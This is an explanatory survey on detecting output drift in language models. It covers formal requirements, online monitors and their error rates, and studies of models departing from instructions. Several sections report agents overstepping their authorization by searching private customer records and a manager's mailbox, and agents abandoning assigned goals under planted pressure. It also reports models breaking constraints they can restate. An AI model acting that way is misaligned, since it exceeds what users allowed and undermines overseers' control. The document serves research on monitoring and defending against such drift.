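# Stating task requirements formally and detecting output drift while a language model generates

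## What is output drift, and what would catch it?

Output drift occurs when a language model's output departs from the requirements of its task while the model is still producing it. A model may start a summary in the requested format and add a forbidden detail two sentences later. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools such as an email account or a file system, may start on the right job and then take a step that its instructions forbid. Work on catching drift draws on two older fields. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against exact rules, provides ways to write requirements that a program can test. Statistics provides ways to turn an imperfect warning signal into a decision with a known error rate. Both have to work with text that the model produces one small piece at a time.

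### Generation, token by token

A language model takes a piece of text, the prefix, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with the prefix "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software running the model then picks one token. If it picks "all", that word is added to the prefix and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" at 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

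One way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Another is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. In the same example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Sampling is more common, and because of it the same request can produce an acceptable output on one run and a faulty one on the next. Greedy decoding removes that randomness but can still produce a bad output because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a choice that is best at one step may look poor in hindsight.

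For an output of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and a prompt x, the whole procedure amounts to

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already in place, and the loop has no step for removing a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such generation, because the model cannot undo an early error, which may then spread through everything that follows. The model can write a correction later, but the faulty words stay in the output. Models that reason at length before answering can revise a draft in their reasoning, but the same loop still generates the answer.

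A single token can make a correct answer impossible. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. If the output so far is "1+2", it can still become a correct answer, because the 2 may be the first digit of 221, and 1+221 meets the request. If the next token is "+", the 2 is a complete even number, and no continuation can make the answer correct.

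In prose, early tokens constrain later ones more loosely. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) traces an answer in which an early token settles the domain, Britain, which narrows the possible names without determining one. A later token settles the name, Nicola, and the words in between follow almost automatically. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call it "hallucination snowballing" when a model over-commits to an early mistake and makes further ones that it would otherwise have avoided.

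### Drift and the system against it

Output drift happens within a single response or agent run, while the model stays the same. A deployed model's behaviour can also change over weeks or months, as its provider updates it or a business trains it further on its own data. Kaplan (2026) calls this disposition drift in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

Researchers have several names for related problems. *Know When To Stop* (2024) uses "semantic drift" for a text that begins with correct facts and goes on to incorrect ones. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses "context drift" for a gradual divergence from the user's goal across the turns of a conversation. Some failures are gradual, as the word "drift" suggests, but others happen in a single token, as the stray plus sign shows, and a system that looks only for gradual decline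 would miss them.

A system for catching output drift must state the requirements, measure how far the output departs from them, and act on the result. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do the measuring and acting. At each step, a program called a monitor reads the prefix and obtains a signal about it, such as another model's estimate of the probability that the output is acceptable. The first time the signal crosses a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The system can then halt generation, pass the output to a stronger checker or call in a human reviewer. Constrained decoding acts earlier, before the model chooses each token, by removing any that would make the requirement impossible to meet.

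Each job can fail even if the others succeed. A monitor that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong thing if the requirement is badly stated. Timing matters more for agents than for text, because software can delete a forbidden sentence before the user sees it but can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

### One summary, four requirements

Suppose a user wants a summary of a press release about a city's new buses, with exactly three bullets, at most 60 words, no prices and a formal tone. The first job is to split this request into conditions that can be checked separately. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, prompt a language model to split an instruction into atomic constraints, each a single condition, and to write a checking function for each. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a technical report on a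 reasoning model, gives an example of a machine-readable form. A request for at least three bullets and fewer than 100 words becomes two named checks, one with a bullet count of 3 and the other with a word count of 100 and the relation "less than". The bullet check has no place for "at least", so this first job can lose part of the request's meaning.

Checking functions suit only some conditions. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard constraints, such as length and format, which fixed rules or code can verify, from soft constraints, such as style and coherence, which require an assessment of meaning. They use a second language model to judge the soft constraints. In the bus summary, the bullet count and word limit are hard constraints, and the tone is a soft one. The ban on prices is hard once somebody has decided what a price looks like. A program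 that searches for a currency sign followed by digits will find "$610,000" but miss "six hundred thousand dollars".

A hard requirement is one that a program can check, but the program may be wrong. Li and colleagues accept a checking function if it runs and scores above 80% on six test cases, so a function that gets one of the six wrong still passes.

A finished summary can be checked with a yes or a no, but checking a prefix needs a third answer because much of the text has yet to appear. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the standard definition for rules about events in time. Given a prefix, a rule is true (met) if every possible continuation satisfies it, false (broken) if none does, and undecided (written "?") otherwise.

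Considering infinite continuations suits software that runs without end, but a summary has an end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) works with finite sequences and divides the undecided cases in two. In a temporary violation, the output would fail if it ended now but could still recover. In a temporary satisfaction, it would pass if it ended now but could still fail.

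Now let the model write. The first bullet reads "The city will replace 40 diesel buses with electric models by 2028." The second reads "The first vehicles enter service on two central routes in March." The third reads "Each bus costs $610,000." The three hard requirements then receive these verdicts:

| Output so far | Exactly three bullets | At most 60 words | No prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | undecided | undecided | undecided |
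| Two bullets, 23 words | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Third bullet up to "Each bus costs", 26 words | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Third bullet up to "$610,000", 27 words | undecided | undecided | broken |
| Finished | met | met | broken |

The price breaks its rule immediately and permanently, because nothing the model writes afterwards can remove it. The 61st word would break the word limit in the same way. Neither rule can count as met before the summary ends, because the model might still write a price or too many words. The "exactly three bullets" rule is temporarily violated at two bullets, temporarily satisfied at three, and permanently violated at four. A monitor can therefore report failure on this rule early, but success only at the end. For a requirement to mention the delivery date, a monitor could report success as soon as the date appears, but failure only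 if the output ends without it.

In the row for "Each bus costs", "undecided" is the correct verdict because the sentence could continue "more to buy and less to run". But a price is now a likely continuation, and the three verdicts describe which continuations are possible but not how probable they are. That is the reason to compute a drift score, a number meant to rise as the output departs from its requirements. It can give warning before any rule is broken, but the warning may be wrong, since the model might have written the harmless sentence.

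A request can also be certain to fail while each of its requirements is still undecided. Suppose the first two bullets of the bus summary had used exactly 60 words. The bullet rule would be undecided because a third bullet could follow, and the word limit would be undecided because the model could stop there. But no continuation could satisfy both if a bullet must contain at least one word. A monitor that checks each requirement separately would detect the clash only when the 61st word or the end token arrived. Amjad and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which two rules are each undecided but joining them with "or" gives a combination that is certain to be true from the start.

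Tone doesn't fit neatly into any of this, because there is no agreed definition that a program could use to determine which continuations would pass. If the third bullet read "Each bus costs a bomb", most readers would call the phrase informal, but they could disagree about whether one such phrase makes the summary informal, or whether two formal sentences after it would make up for it. A monitor can get a judge's score for the text so far, but somebody has to decide how bad a score must be before the system acts.

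### Counting a monitor's errors

Scores and judges make mistakes of two kinds, and the usual way to describe them starts from a table of counts. Imagine that people have read 1,000 summaries and found 100 that break a requirement, and that a monitor has processed the same 1,000:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable summaries | 45 | 855 | 900 |

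Recall, which Schirmer and colleagues call power, is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The share of alarms that are false is easily confused with this rate but is much higher, at 45 of 125, or 36%. The gap widens as failures become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries had been bad, the same two rates would have produced 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

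Both rates count whole outputs, and a monitor that checks each output as it is generated has many chances to make a mistake on it. If an acceptable output has 50 steps and each carries an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Evaluating such a monitor also involves measuring detection delay, which is unnecessary when checking finished text. Schirmer and colleagues define this delay as the average fraction of an output's steps that the monitor has processed when it raises a correct alarm.

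Recall and the false-alarm rate both depend on the alarm threshold, the score at which the system intervenes. A more sensitive threshold raises both. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Suppose two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad output scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one acceptable output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

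The AUROC depends only on ranking, so dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defends it as a measure of how well a model separates two groups, but adds that no value of it shows a model is useful, because it leaves out how much harm each kind of error does. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose, including those that flag half of all acceptable outputs. Suppose one detector ranks half of the bad outputs above every acceptable one and scatters the other half at random among the acceptable ones. A second detector ranks every bad output above three quarters of the acceptable ones and below the remaining quarter. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about half of the bad outputs and the second catches none.

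## How far do language models drift from their instructions?

Anyone building a monitor needs to know how often models drift, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common failures are. Researchers have measured how often and when drift occurs in generated articles, conversations and agent runs. Most of them score drift afterwards, against labels or a reference run, so their scores measure how much drift there is to detect but could not serve as live alarms.

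### Correct facts first, wrong ones later

An early measurement comes from *Know When To Stop*, whose authors had LLaMa2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, write 500 Wikipedia-style biographies. Software split each text into single facts, about 44 on average, and checked them against Wikipedia. The drift measure then finds the best place to cut the text in two. For a cut after k of the N facts,

score(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the other N − k facts that are wrong),

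and the text's score is the highest value over all permitted cuts. In the paper's worked example, the best cut comes after eight facts. Before it 88% of the facts are correct, and after it 78% are wrong, which gives 0.83. A text with all its correct facts first and all its wrong ones afterwards would score 1.

LLaMa2-70B averaged 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. These averages do not mean that nearly every text drifts, because the score uses the best cut, and facts in random order can also score well. For example, if a biography has 47 facts and 21 are correct, including the first, a cut right after the first fact gives ½ × (1 + 26/46), or 0.78, whatever the order of the rest. The paper reports that ruling out cuts near the ends changes the scores only slightly. The drift is still real, and the paper's better evidence for it is a test against shuffled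 versions of the same facts, which found significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies.

Drift also started early. In 37% of the texts, the best cut fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first wrong one.

If wrong facts cluster at the end, stopping sooner should raise accuracy. One of several stopping rules tested ends the text as soon as the end token is among the model's five most probable next tokens. Another has the model write the same biography several more times and stops when the original's sentences no longer resemble those in the other versions, a sign that the model may be making things up. Resampling, which was also tested, has the model write five versions of each sentence and keeps the one that best matches the other biographies.

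| Method | Facts per text | Correct | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44 | 45% | all |
| Stop at the best cut (requires the labels) | 10 | 82% | 42% |
| Stop when the end token is in the top five | 14 | 58% | 43% |
| Stop when versions disagree | 13 | 68% | 46% |
| Resample each sentence | 40 | 53% | not reported |
| Resample, and stop when versions disagree | 17 | 67% | 54% |

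Stopping early discards more than half of the correct facts, even when the best stopping point is known exactly. It may also break a requirement if the task sets a minimum length. Resampling keeps the text close to its original length but needs roughly 40 times the computation.

### Does drift level off in conversation?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level during a conversation rather than growing with every turn, even though each new message adds to what the model has to reconcile with its original instructions. In their controlled test, open models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules. Each rewrite must have exactly three bullets, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Meanwhile, the user makes requests that conflict with these rules, starting with a more conversational style and a personal anecdote.

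At each turn t, the researchers compare the test model's next-token probabilities, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, which stands in for a model that keeps to the goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Dₜ = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37.

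The running average settled at about 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. To show that something pulls the divergence back towards a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fit a line to its changes between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ + noise.

If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by falls, and the expected change is zero when the value is −a/b. For the 70B model, a is 15.5 and b is −1.05, so that value is 14.8.

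This fit is weak evidence for a restoring force. If Dₜ were pure noise around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, an unusually high value would still tend to be followed by a lower one. The expected slope would be −1, and the line would explain half of the variance in the changes (an R² of 0.5). For the 70B model, the slope is −1.05 and the R² is 0.49. The data are consistent with no growth over eight turns, but there is no sign in them of a force that corrects drift, and eight turns are too few to rule out a slow rise.

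Other fitted values match the theory less well. When the researchers added reminders of the rules, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44. Under their equation, each deviation from the stable level would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would grow instead of settling. Reminders lowered the 8B model's estimated stable level from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised the 70B model's from 14.8 to 15.7. In a more realistic test with simulated airline and retail customers, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

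Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has broken a requirement, because two models with different habits of wording will diverge from the first turn even if both obey every rule. Counting broken rules directly gives less reassuring results. *StateWise* (2026) tested the same 8B model in conversations whose constraints changed along the way, and adherence fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), by contrast, a much smaller model was told to answer only in French while the user kept asking, in English, for the next chapter of a story. The French share fell from 90% to between 81% and 87% after the first turn and stayed in that range. Whether drift levels off therefore seems to depend on what the later turns ask for.

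Researchers also differ on whether models forget their instructions or disregard them. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) used a logic solver to track the commitments in 816 problems and report contradictions to the model. Afterwards, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke an earlier commitment even though the recorded commitments were consistent with one another. Kawada calls this forgetting. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) can distinguish the two by having the model restate its constraints at the end. A case counts as "knows-but-violates" if the restatement is at least 80% accurate but the final proposal still breaks or stretches a constraint. Reminding such a model of its constraints, the obvious remedy for forgetting, would give it no new information.

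### Agents pressed towards another goal

An agent can drift through what it does as well as what it writes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, sets one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails then push for a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering the agent to switch. The score compares this run with a baseline run that has no such pressure:

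goal drift = aligned share of investment in the baseline run − aligned share in the test run.

The aligned share is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal. Goal drift is the aligned share in the baseline run minus the aligned share under pressure, with negative results counted as zero. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its goal drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Comparing against the baseline keeps ordinary investing mistakes out of the score.

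The four models, all from 2024, drifted a great deal when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly vanished with a stronger prompt that called profit the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore emissions. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore come from how the models interpreted it, since an agent told only to maximise profits could reasonably give some weight to a stakeholder's worries about pollution.

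In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were worse at selling stocks left over from the temporary goal than at avoiding new purchases that conflicted with the main one.

Arike and colleagues suspected that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. But most of the correlations behind the pattern-matching explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

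Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each step separately, so an agent could recover from earlier drift. When an agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks. With a strong statement of the goal, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

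The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the takeover followed a 32-step temporary phase. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

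Newer models can still drift under direct pressure that appeals to values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over a security check, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, the model showed no comparable drift. A monitor would have to flag violations of the speed rule because they break an instruction, even though many users would prefer the safer code.

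### Overstepping without pressure

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody argues against those instructions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's authorization as the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. A run drifts if at least one action falls outside these limits, and the drift rate is the share of runs that drift. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

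The study tested 13 models on 648 tasks, for a total of 25,207 runs. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks, but only 40% without overstepping. The Llama models overstepped in less than 18% of runs, partly because they got less done. Overstepping was not just random variation, because on tasks where the three models with the highest rates overstepped in at least one of four runs, they did so in about 85% of the runs.

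These figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task contains a tempting shortcut and the researchers normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one. They report that 86% of the tasks had at least one successful run that stayed within the task's limits, which suggests that overstepping was usually avoidable. But when a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a workable way to finish within the limits. Some of the limits also come from professional norms that the user never stated, so an agent can break them without violating any written instruction.

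Reading too much data was the most common violation for nearly every model, and it happened most often between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Going beyond the task's scope or time limit happened most often between 60% and 80%. A monitor that becomes stricter only late in a run would miss much of the unauthorized reading.

### Rules in coding-agent instruction files

Many software projects include a text file of standing rules that a coding agent reads when it starts work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how well agents follow one such rule: begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular comment. The agents never added the comment without the file, so when they did add it, they were following the rule.

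Across 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the size of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance with the rule, which was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line one. The rule's position, the number of files and a contradictory instruction in another file had no detectable effect either. The evidence that there is truly no effect is strong only for file size and contradiction.

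The amount of code the agent had already written did matter. The odds of compliance, meaning the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later. The drop varied widely between tasks, from about 17% per function when agents built an analytics dashboard to 4.5% when they reworked a sidebar and almost nothing when they added a login system. McMillan found this pattern while analysing the data, not by setting out to test it, and says that others should replicate it.

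The decline was uneven. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agents still followed the rule in 55% of the later functions.

### Is length itself to blame?

As outputs get longer, the model usually also faces more pressure, more of its own mistakes and harder parts of the task. Experiments that try to separate the effect of length from these other factors have had mixed results. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when the added text contains nothing distracting. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy in that experiment fell by between 14% and 85%. Arike and colleagues found that a long message of one repeated token had little effect, but they were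 testing whether the model kept to its goal, not whether it could solve a problem. Both results can be true, since a model might make more arithmetic errors in a long context and still buy the right kind of stock.

Other evidence counts against length as the main cause. *Know When To Stop* found no correlation between a biography's length and its drift score. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), which has agents restore missing parts of web applications, success fell as more repairs depended on one another, even among runs with similar amounts of text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model broke down in some runs. The breakdowns showed no clear correlation with the filling of the context window, the most text a model can read at once.

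Menon and colleagues found more drift after 32 steps of a temporary goal than after 16, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer runs also contained twice as many steps of the old behaviour for the agent to copy. The GPT-5 mini result has the same problem, because the model's context contained more arguments against its rule by the ninth request than by the first.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) suggests three reasons why a model's factual writing might become less accurate as it gets longer. Early errors may cause later ones, a long text may be harder to keep consistent, or the model may run out of facts it knows well. If the model is running out of facts, asking for less detail should help more than clearing its context.

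Most of these results make sense if the content of the earlier text matters more than its length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their own past errors, and that showing them only the most recent turns helps. This works only when the task doesn't need older information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising research by Sinha and colleagues, reports that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Reasoning helped less reliably with inherited goals. In Menon and colleagues' takeover test, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but still struggled to pursue it.

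## Can a request be turned into formal requirements without changing its meaning?

Many of the drift measurements above used rules that a program can check easily, such as exactly three bullets or a fixed comment at the start of each function. Ordinary requests are less precise, so before a program can check one, a person or a model has to extract the separate requirements, decide which are checkable, translate those into a formal language, and confirm that the translation preserves the user's meaning. Language models can now attempt all four steps, but they make errors at each.

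### A short reply with no competitors

Suppose a broadband company tells its support assistant: "Keep the reply short and do not mention competitors." The company has two rivals, Beacon and Orbita. A model splits the instruction into two requirements and writes a formal specification. A reply y passes if

words(y) ≤ 100, and no name in the list {Beacon, Orbita} appears in y.

As with the word limit and the price ban in the bus summary, a monitor can check both conditions while the assistant writes. But the translation contains two decisions that the company never made. "Short" has become 100 words, whatever the customer asked, and "mention" has become "name". Some replies therefore get the wrong verdict:

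| Reply | Specification | What the company would think |
|---|---|---|
| "You can get the same speed for $10 less from the provider with the orange vans." | pass | unacceptable |
| A 95-word answer to "Are you open on Sunday?" | pass | unacceptable |
| An empty reply | pass | unacceptable |
| "Hold the reset button until the beacon on top turns green." | fail | fine |
| A 120-word list of repair steps, all of them necessary | fail | fine |

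The first reply describes a competitor without naming it. The fourth fails because the program ignores capitalization so that it catches careless spellings of the competitor's name.

The empty reply passes because both conditions only forbid things. The company also wants the assistant to answer the customer, but didn't think to say so. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

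A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the replies the company would accept. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition for programs. A specification is too weak if it accepts replies the company would reject, and too strong if it rejects replies the company would accept. The broadband specification has both faults, and fixing one can worsen the other. Adding "provider" to the banned words would catch the mention of the orange vans, but it would also block "Your provider settings are in the main menu." If the company used the specification for constrained decoding, the assistant could not write "beacon" at all, and the mistake would not show up as a failed check.

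### Finding the requirements and choosing which to check

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, measured the first three steps separately. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of three robot tasks: delivering coffee, transporting objects with a user's guidance, and working in a factory. The researchers had written 71 requirements by hand, and Gemini produced 55. According to a model used to match the two sets, 28 of the handwritten requirements had no counterpart among Gemini's.

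The missing requirements often dealt with things going wrong, such as how to detect a failure or avoid an endless loop. In the transport task, the model left out the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance.

For the second step, the model labelled each requirement as verifiable or not. A requirement counts as unverifiable if it concerns something the system cannot observe, or a general design aim that the formal language cannot express. The model labelled 63 of the 71 requirements correctly (88.7%), but a filter that let everything through would have scored 73%, because 52 of them were verifiable. The model correctly labelled 49 of those 52 and wrongly labelled 5 of the other 19 as verifiable.

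A requirement that is filtered out of the specification is still part of the request. If a user asks for a polite reply and the system drops "polite" because no program can check it, somebody still has to judge the tone. A user who sees only a list of passed checks may assume that the tone was checked too.

In the third step, 69 of the model's 72 formal queries had valid syntax, and 56 (77.8%) counted as correct. Of those 56, only 25 exactly matched the researchers' versions, and a judge model accepted the other 31 as equivalent. Among the valid queries that didn't match exactly, the judge accepted all 25 in the factory task but only 3 of 12 in the transport task, so the 77.8% figure depends heavily on the judge.

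The researchers gave each step a correct version of the previous step's output, so these figures don't include errors carried over from earlier steps. As a rough estimate, if 61% of requirements survive extraction at least in part, 94% of those survive the filter, and the model translates 78% of those correctly, only about 44% of the original requirements would reach the monitor intact.

### Valid syntax and the right meaning

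Software can check a formula's syntax automatically, but testing its meaning requires something to compare it with, such as an expert's formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and reported that models produced valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

The syntax and meaning figures come from different tasks. The syntax figure comes mainly from 2023–2025 studies of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "no shipping until payment". The meaning figures come from a single 2024 benchmark for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which people use to describe a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can find the steps between them. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for the meaning figures their lowest grade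 of certainty.

That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, into PDDL. Software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained further on the task.

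A planner can solve a mistranslated puzzle because it receives only the translation, not the original request. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists several kinds of mistranslation, including a weakened goal, a missing constraint and an altered object type. But the 24.8% probably exaggerates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the puzzles. Many errors came from models adding type labels to objects when the supplied rules had none, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored those labels.

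Newer studies of LTL are more varied. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents and judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, used 1,475 formulas, most of them randomly generated, with four English descriptions of each. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) introduces a system built to translate requirements in context and compares it with older general models. *LTLGuard* (2026) improves small models by restricting their output to valid syntax and giving them relevant examples.

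| Study | Model or system | Valid syntax | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (PDDL) | GPT-4o | 96% | 25% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five examples | 80% | 15% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own system | 94% | 28% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, unaided | 51% | 31% |
| *LTLGuard* | the same model, with its help | 93% | 67% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, without examples | not reported | 68% |
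| Tagliaferro and colleagues (robot queries) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 78% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, first attempt | not reported | 83% |

The newer models have higher scores, but the tasks differ too much for the table to show how fast models are improving. Current models are newer than any in the table and may do better. In every study that measured both syntax and meaning, scores for correct meaning were well below those for correct syntax, so a formula that software accepts may still be wrong.

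Some kinds of requirement are harder to translate than others. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas grew more complex, while Newcomb and Ochoa found that some short sentences were among the hardest to translate. One of their requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and on average only 17% of attempts translated it correctly. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula meaning "whenever automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is available at the next step." If either condition holds, the "whenever" part is false, and the formula is true whether or not the override is available. A monitor using this formula would therefore permit the override in exactly the cases that the requirement forbids.

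Across all six models, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only 2 syntax errors, but 32 formulas omitted part of the requirement and 23 could be true even when the system violated it. A model can make a similar mistake with "Do not mention competitors" by translating the part about names and omitting the rest.

Errors in the English descriptions can also distort these scores. In Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, language models paraphrased the descriptions. After people rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, the average score rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points. The reviewers looked only at sentences that every model had failed to translate, so their corrections could raise the scores but not lower them.

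### Specifications that let errors through

Research on programs examines specifications that are too weak more closely. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 faulty C programs and the requirements they were supposed to meet. The models had to write specifications without knowing that the programs were faulty. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that had valid syntax and appeared faithful to the requirement. This may be an undercount, especially for GPT-5.5, because the automatic method could not classify 303 of that model's 727 valid specifications.

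The verifier accepted between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs, depending on the model. In more than half of these cases, the model had apparently written the code's mistake into the specification. The same could happen with text if a system writes its checks after seeing a draft. A model that has processed the orange-vans reply might interpret "mention" as "name", since the draft names nobody. Writing the specification before generation starts avoids this.

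A specification can also pass a verifier because it requires very little. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined nearly 15,000 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them from language models, and found that 22.7% placed no condition on the program's result. They also tested whether specifications accepted correct outputs and rejected deliberately altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications did both most of the time.

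This test also shows what to repair in a specification. If it rejects a correct output, its condition on outputs is too strong, and if it accepts an altered output, that condition is too weak. Misu and colleagues score conditions on inputs separately. Coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks when they received these scores while working.

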